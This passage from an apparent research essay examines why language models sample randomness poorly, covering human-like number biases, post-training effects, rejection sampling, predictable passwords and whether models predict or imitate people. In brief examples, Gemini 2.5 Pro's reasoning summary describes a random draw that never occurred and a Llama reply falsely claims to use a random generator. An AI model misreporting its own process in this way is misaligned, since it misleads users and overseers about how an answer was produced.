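Typicality bias alone also doesn't explain why tuned models avoid round numbers. Base models chose multiples of 10 at close to a fair rate, and 50 was their most common top choice from 1 to 100. Sharpening those preferences should have left many tuned models choosing 50. If raters liked familiar numbers, tuned models should have chosen round numbers even more often, because people produce those most readily in other settings.

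The formula can fit the result only if raters consider some acceptable answers better than others. Someone who thinks 73 looks more random than 50 may rate 73 as the better answer, which would change r_true. The avoidance would then come from people's ideas about randomness, and typicality bias would at most strengthen it. People who write example responses for supervised fine-tuning could pass on the same ideas without any ratings.

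Ansari suggests that tuning data may carry human habits of choosing numbers, but he did not test this. It is plausible because the 200,000 people surveyed also avoided multiples of 10. A direct test would be to remove requests for random numbers from an open model's tuning data and train the model again. If it still avoided round numbers, it must have learned this from something more general than examples of the task.

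## Describing a distribution without being able to sample from it

To flip a fair coin, a language model only has to give heads and tails equal probability, because the software makes the random choice. Models can state that a fair coin lands heads half the time. But when Jang and colleagues asked gpt-4o for a random flip in 200 separate calls, 85% of the answers were heads.

Uneven distributions came out even worse. The researchers gave the probability of each option and asked for one answer per call:

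| Distribution requested | What gpt-4o returned |
|---|---|
| A 70%, B 30% | A every time |
| Three options at 50%, 30% and 20% | The first option 98% of the time |
| 1 or 5, with equal probability | 1 every time |
| Five options, from 40% down to 5% | The first option every time |

When the probabilities of A and B were swapped, gpt-4o switched to B. It was evidently using the percentages, but it chose the most probable option, as if the question had one best answer.

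Jang and colleagues tried eight ways of asking for single draws, including step-by-step reasoning. The average total variation distance from the target was at least 0.43 for each. When they asked gpt-4o to describe the distribution instead, the distance fell to 0.03, but the request already contained the percentages, so the model had little to do but repeat them. Their test with 100 survey questions is more convincing because gpt-4o had to rely on what it had learned about public opinion. Its descriptions of how Americans would answer were 0.22 away from the real results on average. When it played one respondent at a time, the pooled answers were 0.46 away.

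### From a stated percentage to a token probability

A model has to learn to turn a percentage it can state into a token probability, because nothing in the software does this conversion. Its later training may work against this learning. If training rewards each answer separately, the model does best by always giving the highest-scoring answer. Jang and colleagues suggest rewarding groups of answers instead, but they have not tested this.

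They also found that the scores gpt-4o gave its top two options differed by 3.75 to more than 16 points. With a gap of 14 points, the first option is about 1.2 million times as likely as the second. At a temperature of 2, the highest OpenAI allows, it is still about 1,100 times as likely. A 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17.

Other requests make it harder to convert a distribution into token probabilities. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, point out that "move left" and "move right" begin with the same token, so the model can only choose between them at the second. A decimal number takes several tokens, and each needs the right probabilities given the ones before it. A model that reasons first may settle on an answer before it writes the final token, so sampling that token adds no randomness.

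Base models can do better than this. Jang and colleagues compared three 7- and 8-billion-parameter base models with their instruction-tuned versions on five stated distributions. The average distance from the stated distribution was 0.19 to 0.20 for the base models and 0.34 to 0.54 for the tuned ones. On a fair coin, the distance for the base version of Llama 3.1 was only 0.05, and 200 fair flips would give about 0.03 by chance. For another model, OLMo 2, the average distance grew at each stage of tuning, from 0.24 to 0.44.

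Much of the sampling problem therefore comes from post-training. But all three base models missed both uneven five-way distributions by at least 0.30, perhaps because base models are poor at following instructions. Tuning also doesn't always make sampling worse. The tuned Llama came within 0.02 of a 70/30 split, while its base version missed by 0.15.

### One draw per call or many draws per answer

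When the model is asked for one coin flip per call, it assigns the same probabilities each time, so a bias towards heads persists however many calls you make. The model can balance the totals if it generates all the flips in one long answer, because it can use its earlier flips, but the flips are then no longer independent.

In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) compared the two methods by testing 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 distributions. These ranged from familiar ones, such as a biased coin or the bell curve, to ones used mainly by statisticians, such as the chi-square distribution. For each distribution, every model had to produce 1,000 numbers in a single answer and another 1,000 in separate calls. They then applied a statistical test that a perfect sampler would pass about 99% of the time.

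With single answers, GPT-4o did best, passing on 6 of the 15 distributions, while the median model passed on one. With separate calls, ten models passed on none. The exception, Llama 4 Scout, passed on a coin that should land on 1 with probability 0.7. Eight of the other models missed that target by 27 to 32 percentage points, about as much as if they had always answered 1.

Even the passes are weak evidence of random sampling, because the tests measure only how often each value appears, not in what order. Gu and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes repeated the same values every ten numbers in a long list of digits. A list that cycled from 0 to 9 would contain each digit equally often but be completely predictable. When the researchers asked for one digit at a time and showed the model all its earlier ones, the digits were fairly evenly distributed,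 but the model tended not to repeat recent ones.

The results of Zhao and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that models do worse as distributions become more complex. GPT-4o passed on all three of the simplest distributions, none of the four in the middle group, and three of the eight most complex. The researchers also measured how far, on average, the numbers would have to move to match the target. That distance tends to be larger for distributions that are more spread out, whatever their complexity.

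They also report that the match gets worse as the number of draws increases. This is plausible for draws made in one long answer, where errors can build up. It is hard to explain for separate calls, because the model's probabilities should be the same in each one, so more calls should measure the error more precisely without making it larger.

The same problem appears in ordinary writing tasks. Zhao and colleagues asked for 1,000 medical exam questions whose correct answers were equally likely to be A, B, C or D. GPT-4o made B the correct answer in 47% of them and D in 5.5%. In another task, models had to describe people in coats for an image generator, using seven coat colours equally often. Llama 3.3 made 96% of the coats green.

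### Supplying the chance from outside

Models do much better when they are given a random number and only have to process it. Gu and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the number 0.639 and asked it to choose evenly among seven colours. The model divided the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal parts, found that the number fell in the fifth and answered "purple", the fifth colour. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters could use such numbers to produce evenly distributed digits, and those with at least 8 billion could also produce numbers that followed a bell curve. Without a supplied number, even Gemini 3 Pro failed both tasks.

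The models could also imitate a pseudo-random generator, a program that starts from a number called a seed and applies fixed arithmetic to produce numbers that look random. Gu and colleagues put the program's code and a new seed in each prompt and had the models work through the steps in writing. For digits from 0 to 9, Qwen3-4B got the program's exact result 93% of the time, Qwen3-8B 98%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 94%, and Qwen3-1.7B only 21%. The models struggled with a program that generates numbers from a bell curve, which required them to multiply very large numbers.

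All of this depends on the seed. When the models had to choose their own, they favoured certain seeds, and the bias returned.

Letting a model run code did not always solve the problem either. The Gemini models wrote suitable Python programs, but the results repeated from call to call, probably because the code environment always started from the same seed. The researchers then told the models to use a changing seed, such as the current time. Gemini 3 Pro did so and sampled correctly, but the Gemini 2.5 models sometimes left out the necessary line.

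A model's written reasoning can also describe a random draw that never happened. In one example, a summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning mentions an internal pseudo-random generator that produced the number 3. The model had no such generator, and its final answer was 8.

The consequences can be serious when an opponent is watching. Gu and colleagues told models to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability, so that an attacker could not predict the choice. An inspector choosing at random would miss an attack 75% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose server C in 70% of 1,024 calls and server D in 0.1%. An attacker who noticed this and attacked D would succeed 99.9% of the time.

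### Verbalised rejection sampling

Xiao, Zenn and colleagues found a way to use outside chance without giving the model a number to convert. In *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025), they adapted rejection sampling, a standard method for turning draws from one distribution into draws from another. Suppose you want to draw a 1 30% of the time and a 0 otherwise, but you have only a fair coin marked 0 and 1:

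1. Flip the coin.
2. If it shows 0, keep the result.
3. If it shows 1, keep it with a probability of 3/7 (about 43%). Otherwise discard it and flip again.

Out of 100 flips you would keep about 50 zeros and 21 ones, so about 30% of the results you kept would be ones. The general rule is to accept a proposed result x with this probability:

P(accept x) = P(x) / (M × Q(x))

P(x) is the probability of x in the distribution you want, Q(x) is its probability in the one you draw from, and M is the largest value of P(x)/Q(x). In the example, M is 0.7/0.5, or 1.4.

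In the verbalised version, a program flips the fair coin. The prompt describes both distributions in words and includes the result of the flip. The model reasons in writing and then accepts or rejects the result. The program repeats this until the model has accepted enough results.

Xiao and colleagues tested this on four models, including Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek-V3. They used 101 target probabilities from 0 to 1, collected 100 results for each, and added up the gaps between the requested and actual shares of ones. Llama's total error was 19.8 when it chose 0 or 1 directly and 6.1 when it used rejection sampling. Even a perfect sampler would have an error of about 3, because 100 draws rarely match a percentage exactly. Across the four models, rejection sampling cut the error by more than half in most cases.

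This is surprising at first, since accepting a result with a probability of 43% is itself a biased coin flip. But the model has less to do because the program supplies some of the randomness. If the program proposes 0 in the example, the model should always accept it, and models handle certainties well. When the target is 50%, the model should accept every proposal, so all the randomness comes from the program.

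Errors in the remaining decisions also matter less. Suppose the model accepts ones 53% of the time instead of 43%. The final share of ones would be about 35% instead of 30%, so an error of ten percentage points in the decision would become an error of less than five in the result. Xiao and colleagues prove a general limit:

distance from target ≤ QMc / (1 − QMc)

Here Q is the probability that the program proposes the result the model should sometimes reject, and c is the largest error in the model's probability of accepting it. In the example, QMc is 0.5 × 1.4 × 0.1, or 0.07, so the distance cannot exceed 0.075.

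The wording of the prompt might have helped too. To test this, the researchers removed the outside randomness by always proposing 1, and chose the target so that the model should accept it with the required probability. They also tried a version of the prompt that told Llama to calculate M, which it had often left out. These are the total errors:

| Proposed result | Original prompt | Prompt that explains M |
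|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 11.9 | 18.5 |
| Fair coin flip | 6.1 | 7.4 |

The original wording helped, but apparently not by leading Llama to the right calculation. With the corrected calculation, almost all of the improvement disappeared unless a real coin flip was involved. This supports the researchers' conclusion that most of the benefit comes from the method.

### Passwords that repeat

This weakness affects the passwords that language models generate. In *Vibe Password Generation*, published in early 2026, the security company Irregular describes asking Claude Opus 4.6 for a password in 50 new conversations. The model produced only 30 different passwords, one of them 18 times. More than half began with a capital G, and the second character was usually 7. Nearly all of GPT-5.2's passwords began with v.

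Security researchers measure password strength in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. A random 16-character password drawn from 70 characters has about 98 bits. Irregular estimated that Claude's passwords had about 27 bits, based on how often each character appeared at each position. This overstates their strength, because an attacker who tried Claude's most common password first would have been right 36% of the time. Raising the temperature to 1, the maximum for Claude, made little difference, and the same password appeared twice in ten attempts.

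Coding agents have access to easy-to-run programs that generate secure passwords, but do not always use them. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, usually used one when Irregular asked it to "generate" a password, but wrote the password itself when asked to "suggest" one. The security expert Bruce Schneier was not surprised that language models are bad at generating passwords. In *LLMs Generate Predictable Passwords* (2026), he argues that the weakness matters because AI agents acting on their own will be creating accounts.

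### What the sampling limit leaves unexplained

A model could show some of these failures without having learned anything about people. Hardly anyone makes up draws from a chi-square distribution, so models are unlikely to have copied their mistakes from people. No obvious human habit explains the green coats either. Some preferences depend on the order of the options in the prompt. When Gu and colleagues asked for a random choice from "left, right, up, down, fire", the answer was most often "up". When they moved "up" and "down" to the front of the list, the models favoured "left" and "right".

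But a difficulty with sampling explains only why a model gives some answers too often, not which answers it favours. If a request specifies 70% A and 30% B, we might expect the model to favour A because it is more probable. A request for a random digit makes no digit more probable, yet the most common answer is often 7, as it is among people. When Jang and colleagues told gpt-4o not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls, and 37 is also a favourite in surveys of people.

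Qwen3-14B's answers for the bell curve are even harder to explain as choices of the most probable answer. The most probable value is the mean, but the model more often gave values about half a standard deviation to either side. It may have learned to avoid the exact middle because it doesn't look random, much as people seem to rule out numbers that look too obvious.

The meaning of the prompt can also change which answers a model favours. In their master's thesis *Prompting Luck*, Bergqvist, Nørgaard and Nelander (2026) used the open model gpt-oss-20b in place of a slot machine's random number generator. Describing 10 as a lucky number raised its share of the results from about 2% to 16% in one version of the game and from 9% to 15% in another. Mentioning "10 o'clock" had no such effect.

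The sampling limit also doesn't predict that models avoid repetition. A model that could not spread its probabilities might just as well write heads twenty times in a row, but most models switch between heads and tails too often, as people do. Similarly, none of the 50 passwords from Claude that Irregular printed repeats a character, though a random 16-character password has only about a 16% chance of having no repeats.

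The base models that Ansari tested were far closer to uniform than tuned models, but they still mostly favoured 7 when choosing from 1 to 10. This is further evidence that the direction of the bias has a separate source.

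## What the failures show about what a model has learned to do

When asked to choose at random, language models and people favour some of the same answers, such as 7 and heads. This resemblance is limited evidence that the models have learned to act like people, because a model that predicts what people write and a model that imitates them would produce the same text wherever they continue human writing.

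### Why prediction and imitation coincide on human text

Suppose that, in some context, people write each continuation x with probability q(x), and the model gives it probability p(x). The model's average loss in that context splits into two parts:

−Σ q(x) log p(x) = −Σ q(x) log q(x) + Σ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)]

The first term on the right is the entropy of the human text, which measures how unpredictable people are to someone who knows their habits exactly. The model cannot change it. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the text, which is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Training can therefore lower the loss only by bringing p closer to q.

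In the surveys behind the earlier example, 28.4% of people chose 7. The lowest possible loss, 2.17, is the entropy of the survey answers. The uniform forecast's loss was 0.13 higher, and that difference is its divergence from the distribution of those answers.

An ideal model that has learned to predict people's answers minimizes its loss by giving 7 a probability of 28.4%. One that has learned to answer as people do should say 7 in 28.4% of its answers. The software turns probabilities into output in the same way for both, so you couldn't tell them apart even from a million answers.

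This holds only at temperature 1. At temperature 0, even a perfect predictor of the survey would always answer 7, so it would look far more biased than the people it predicts.

The equation also gives little weight to contexts that people rarely write. If one token in a million answers a request for a random digit, a model that answers all such requests uniformly raises its overall loss by only 0.00000013. A real model could therefore have a very low loss and still behave oddly when asked for a coin flip. The loss places no constraint on the model in contexts that people never write, so a predictor and an imitator could behave differently there.

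### Predictors, simulators and a distinct type of system

Yudkowsky calls language models predictors partly because predicting a text can be much harder than writing one like it. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, he imagines an internet list of products of two primes, each followed by its factors. You can write a realistic line by choosing 89 and 97, multiplying them, and putting the product, 8,633, first. A model that reads from left to right has to factor 8,633 to predict the rest of the line.

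Another of Yudkowsky's examples, about made-up words, is closer to the failures with randomness. Any word a person makes up is a genuine human answer, but a predictor has to work out which word that particular person will say. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that could assign a 20% probability to the right nonsense word. He concludes that it would be surprising if models came to think as people do, since their task is different and harder.

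One reviewer on the same page complains that "the task of being a human" has no clear level of difficulty. The reviewer also says that Yudkowsky switched in the comments to a narrower claim, that being human is not enough to do a language model's task.

There is good evidence for the narrower claim. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), 60 people read random passages of web text and guessed each token before seeing it. They got 29% of 18,530 guesses right, while GPT-3 scored 56% on text from the same collection. Every participant did worse than GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth as many parameters as GPT-3. Practice hardly helped. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%. Part of the gap comes from the odd way text splits into tokens, since the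 gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole words.

A single best guess doesn't show how likely a person thinks the other tokens are, so in a second game 54 people judged how likely one candidate token was compared with another. Shlegeris and colleagues used the answers to estimate people's average loss, which was higher than the loss of the smallest version of GPT-2. They warn that people are bad at giving accurate probabilities, which probably explains part of the difference.

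People nonetheless wrote more coherent text than GPT-2 did. A writer needs only one sensible continuation, but a predictor needs good probabilities for all the possible ones, and knowing many facts helps with that. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests that models may predict better than people because they know more facts, and adds that a good predictor may still plan badly.

These results rule out the idea that a model has only one person's expectations. They are still consistent with the imitation account, because a model that could imitate everyone who writes online would need the same wide knowledge.

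In janus's view of models as simulators, a model is a rule for continuing text, much as the laws of physics determine how a situation develops. The model is distinct from any character in the text. The same model could continue a careless student's homework or a program's printout. A human-like error in the homework would be the simulated student's, and it should disappear when the model continues text from another source, such as the program.

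McCoy and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat language models as "a distinct type of system", shaped by its own pressures. They compare the cipher errors to human back pain. The mammalian body plan evolved for walking on four legs, so walking upright strains the human spine. Similarly, a model that developed by predicting text may have weaknesses when it has to decode a message.

They also recommend that researchers first describe a model in its own terms, using experiments based on how it was trained, and only then ask which of its properties people share.

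Calling a model a "predictor" may not distinguish it from a person either. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that, at the level where a model is a predictor of tokens, a person is a predictor of sensory data.

### How much a shared bias can prove

Bayes' rule shows how far a finding should change someone's view of two accounts:

new odds = old odds × P(finding, if the first account is true) / P(finding, if the second is true)

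Models switch between heads and tails too often. Imitation would lead to this, but a prior learned from human text probably would too. If the probability of seeing it is 0.9 under the imitation account and 0.8 under the prior account, the observation multiplies the odds in favour of imitation by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. Someone who initially thought the two accounts equally likely would then raise their probability for imitation from 50% to 53%.

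A result with a probability of 0.9 under one account and 0.2 under the other would multiply the odds by 4.5, raising your confidence in the former from 50% to 82%. You would need about 13 independent findings like the first to move as far. The known similarities are not independent, because a person or a model that switches too often will also write too few long runs and too many sequences with equal numbers of heads and tails. These three similarities therefore count for little more than one.

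The table gives the simplest predictions of each account, to show where they disagree:

| Question | Imitation | Prior | Post-training | Sampling limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which answers does the model favour? | Those people favour | Those common in similar text | Those that tuning made more likely | No prediction |
| How strong is the bias? | As strong as people's | As strong as in the text | Stronger after tuning | Often stronger than people's |
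| Does the base model have it? | Yes | Yes | Little or not at all | Yes, if it cannot sample either |
| Are rare ciphers harder than common ones? | No | Yes | No prediction | No prediction |
| Does the bias fade in text attributed to a program? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Does the model share habits that people rarely write down? | Yes | No | No prediction | No prediction |

The imitation column assumes that the model imitates human output whatever the prompt. A simulator, as janus describes it, would change its behaviour depending on the source of the text, so on the fifth question it should be grouped with the prior account.

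### Comparing the accounts with the evidence

GPT-4 could often decode rot-13 but had difficulty with rot-12. This counts against imitation, because people would probably find the two about equally hard. If the probability of this result were 0.2 under imitation and 0.9 under the prior account, the result would multiply the odds in favour of the prior account by 4.5. Those two probabilities are guesses until someone tests people on the same ciphers. McCoy and colleagues, however, cite studies in which people also did better on a task they had practised than on a similar new one.

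Biases stronger than people's are hard to explain by either imitation or the prior account. A model that matched human answers, for either reason, would choose 7 about as often as people do. Base models come close to this rate, but some tuned models choose 7 nearly every time. Tuning therefore explains the strength of this bias better than either account does.

The cause is less certain for coin flips. Van Koevering and Kleinberg note that they did not fully separate the effects of training data, instruction tuning and token sampling. All six models in their main comparison were tuned, so the experiment cannot show how many of the extra switches existed before tuning.

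Ansari found that the models' most common choices matched the human data only for the range 1 to 10. From 1 to 100, tuned models most often favoured 42, a famous joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. The joke may make 42 more prominent in writing than in people's own choices, but this cannot fully explain the result, because the base models were trained on much the same text and most often favoured 50.

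Tuned models avoid round numbers, as people do, but untuned models don't. This avoidance is therefore hard to explain as a result of predicting web text, though it could still have come from the people who wrote or rated the tuning data.

Most models switch between H and T far more often than the letter counts from the corpus search imply. This is evidence against a very simple version of the prior account, in which the model copies how often H follows T in all text. However, when the two Llama models wrote the letters without spaces, they switched about as rarely as the counts imply. Raw letter counts may therefore matter more in a format that looks less like a list of coin flips.

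The prior account also implies that evidence should gradually overrule a model's prior. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested this by showing models flips of a biased coin. The models often started with a skewed expectation, then broadly followed Bayes' rule as they saw more flips. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to the starting prior rather than to faulty updating. The flips also influenced the models more than an explicit statement of the coin's bias did.

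*BayesBench* (2026) gave models up to 100 flips, one per turn, and asked them to predict the next. If every possible bias is equally likely at the start, the best estimate of the chance of heads is:

(1 + heads so far) / (2 + flips so far)

If every bias of a coin is equally likely beforehand, the probability that the next flip is heads is 67% after three heads in four flips and about 75% after 75 heads in 100. The models' predictions usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often became nearly certain of one side.

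Neither result is strong evidence against imitation, because a person who saw 75 heads in 100 flips would also start to expect heads. The larger models' overconfidence is a problem for the prior account, which holds that a model predicts as well as it can. These models may have treated the request as a question with one right answer, as gpt-4o seemed to do when given percentages to follow.

Cipher accuracy rose a great deal from GPT-3.5 to o1-preview, as the prior account would predict for models that read the coded letters more reliably. Random number generation has not improved in the same way, and larger models sometimes do worse at it. This is also consistent with the prior account. A request for a random number, unlike a coded message, contains no evidence that could correct a bad expectation, so getting better at using evidence doesn't help.

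### What can be said for imitation

Under the imitation account, models may imitate what people write about chance, and the account doesn't require that they copy coin flips from the web. Stories, puzzles and explanations describe random sequences as mixed up and patternless, and a model could learn from them what a convincing sequence looks like. This would explain how a model could switch between heads and tails too often even if it had seen very few real sequences of flips.

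Some of the replies that Van Koevering and Kleinberg collected look like imitations. At least one of Llama's replies included a claim that it was using a random number generator, which it did not have. Another contained the phrase "bad flip (retrying)". Llama had no coin to flip, but a text about a person flipping coins might well mention a bad flip.

However, this reply makes the imitation account very similar to the prior account. On both accounts, the model learned from text how people expect chance to look. They differ only on whether the model would still follow those expectations in a text where no person was choosing the flips.

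A defender of the imitation account could also point to tuning. A base model can continue text by many kinds of writer, and tuning may select one human-like character who answers in every conversation. If so, we should compare the model with a single person, but the human figures come from surveys that asked many people for one digit each. Those surveys don't show what one person would say if asked a thousand times, with their memory erased after each answer. That person might say 7 almost every time, as a tuned model does.

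This is a good objection to treating every exaggerated bias as inhuman. It fits the fact that different models most often give different numbers, since different characters could have different favourites. It explains the cipher failures less well, because a character who can decode rot-13 should also be able to decode rot-12.

The account's flexibility also weakens the support it gets from any one result. It allows equally for a model that gives 7 in 28% of its answers and one that gives it in 99%, so it cannot make either result highly probable in advance. For stronger support, its defenders would have to predict something specific about the character, such as which habits should appear together.

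One reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* thinks the original dispute is losing relevance because developers now also train models on synthetic data and human feedback. In the reviewer's view, a model that only predicts human text was already an academic case by 2024. That case is still useful for interpreting base models, but it cannot show what a tuned model has learned.

### Models trained on text with no human habits

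If a model shows a bias after training on data that contain no human choices, the bias cannot come from imitating people. Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues (2026) trained models on such data in *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?* They invented a small language whose only sentences are the numbers from zero to two million, written in English words, and drew training numbers at random from distributions they specified. The models were similar to GPT-2 but had only about 6.3 million parameters.

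Since they had set the frequencies, they could compare each model with the exact distribution behind its training text, which nobody can do for English. They measured the divergence at the first and last saved versions of each model:

| How often each number occurred | First version | Last version |
|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 0.228 | 0.004 |
| Steadily more often for larger numbers | 0.387 | 0.029 |
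| In a wave that repeats every 10 numbers | 0.427 | 0.007 |
| In a wave that repeats every 3 numbers | 0.688 | 0.732 |

The models learned the first three patterns well. In the wave of ten, the end of a number's name indicates its position in the wave, so "one hundred and twelve" and "one hundred and thirty two" share a position because both numbers end in 2. In the wave of three, the position depends on the remainder after dividing by 3, which can't be read from the words. The model did not learn that pattern and spread its probability evenly. Ranga and colleagues conclude that their models can learn a distribution from clues in the wording but fail when it depends on a deeper property of the numbers.

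Even the successful models had a consistent bias. A model trained on equally frequent numbers gave too much probability to "one" through "ten", the multiples of ten and "one hundred", and most of all to "one". These are the numbers that appear most often inside the names of other numbers, as "one" does in "one hundred and forty".

A model may write the number "one" too often because the word "one" also ends many longer numbers, such as "forty one", where stopping is right. About 55% of the numbers in the language, roughly 1.1 million, begin with "one", and only one of them stops there. After an opening "one", the model should therefore stop with a probability of about 1 in 1.1 million. If the longer numbers made it stop there once in 100,000 times instead, it would write the number "one" about 11 times as often as it should.

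No person preferred "one" in this experiment, so a language model can come to favour a number just by carrying its frequency over from one context to another. Ranga and colleagues think that models of real language may have the same weakness. They cite Gupta and colleagues' finding that models favour heads and that "heads" is more frequent than "tails" in training data. If so, a model could favour heads without having learned how people call a coin.

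The same mechanism cannot explain the preference for 7, because chat models hardly ever choose 1, even though 1 is more common than 7. The artificial models were also tiny, so a larger model with more varied data might learn to keep the contexts apart.

A network can be biased before it is trained on any data. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) reports an experiment with versions of GPT-2 whose parameters were random. Each version generated one sequence of ten symbols, using only two tokens. The researchers defined the complexity of a sequence as the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition, so a constant sequence such as 0000000000 has a complexity of 1, and strict alternation, 0101010101, has a complexity of 2.

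Fair coin flips rarely produce such simple sequences, but the untrained networks generated them far more often. The probability of a sequence fell exponentially as its complexity rose. Normally trained versions of GPT-2 produced simple sequences even more often.

The preference extends to larger models and other kinds of pattern. The same researchers generated lists of numbers from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8 and 15. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a list fell exponentially with the length of the formula needed to generate it, and larger versions of GPT-3 favoured simple lists more than smaller ones did.

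This tendency toward simple sequences could help explain why GPT-4 often alternated strictly between heads and tails at temperature 0. But the simplest sequence is the same side every time, and most chat models hardly ever wrote even three heads in a row. They must have learned to avoid such runs during training, whether from human text or in tuning, strongly enough to reverse the network's initial tendency.

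### Tests that would separate the accounts

A direct test would give a base model the same sequence of coin flips to continue under two descriptions, one attributing it to a student asked to invent flips and the other to a program that calls a random number generator. A good predictor of text, or a simulator, should switch between heads and tails about 60% of the time for the student and 50% for the program. A model that had learned to produce human-like output in general would switch too often in both cases.

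The test would need only about 230 pairs of neighbouring flips, or a dozen sequences of 20, to distinguish a switching rate of 60% from one of 50% at average odds of 100 to 1. With an open model, researchers could read the probabilities directly and avoid the noise of sampling.

To pass the test, a model would have to keep track of what kind of process produced the text. There is some evidence that models can do this. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Should Embeddings Embed?* that the best internal summary for predicting a sequence captures the process behind it. They recovered information about such processes from the activations of trained models.

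Van Koevering and Kleinberg ran something close to the framing test. One of their eight prompts asked for the coin flips that a statistics textbook shows a student, and another asked for a pseudorandom binary string, the kind a program would produce. All six models switched too often under both prompts. This seems to favour imitation, since a model that followed the source named in the prompt should have switched less for the program.

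The comparison is imperfect. Both prompts were instructions to a tuned model, which may answer similarly regardless of who supposedly produced the flips. Neither prompt asked for flips that a person had made up. A textbook author might also choose an example that looks mixed, in which case frequent switching between heads and tails would be a correct prediction.

Another test would use mistakes that people make while typing but usually correct before anyone reads the text. Keystroke recordings would show how often people make them. A model that has learned to imitate the writer might make these mistakes about as often as people do, while one whose habits come only from finished text should make them about as rarely as they appear in that text.

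In Harrison's comparison of random digits, ChatGPT did not share people's habit of counting up or down when saying digits aloud, which is consistent with a model having learned about randomness from writing. Tuning could also have caused the difference, so a base model would be a better subject.

Models get worse at predicting reading times with further training, which supports the same conclusion. Text contains little direct information about reading times, so there is no particular reason to expect a system that learns only from text to match them.

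For the remaining test, researchers could train two small models on the same documents, except that one set contains the number 4 much more often in prices, dates and addresses. Passages in which people choose random numbers would stay the same. If the model trained on more 4s then picked 4 more often when asked for a random number, the cause would be how common the number is in its training text. If both models picked 4 equally often, that would be evidence that they had learned specifically how people choose.

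A similar change would work for ciphers. The researchers could swap "own" and "owl" throughout the training text, so that "a bridge of their owl" became the ordinary phrase. If the prior account is right, the model's usual decoding error should then reverse, so that the model writes "owl" where the letters spell "own".

The artificial number language is a partial version of this test, because Ranga and colleagues controlled every frequency in it. Their results showed that frequency in one context can affect a model's output in another. But the language contained no requests for random numbers and no human choices, so the experiment could not show whether a model would follow frequency or human choices when the two disagree.
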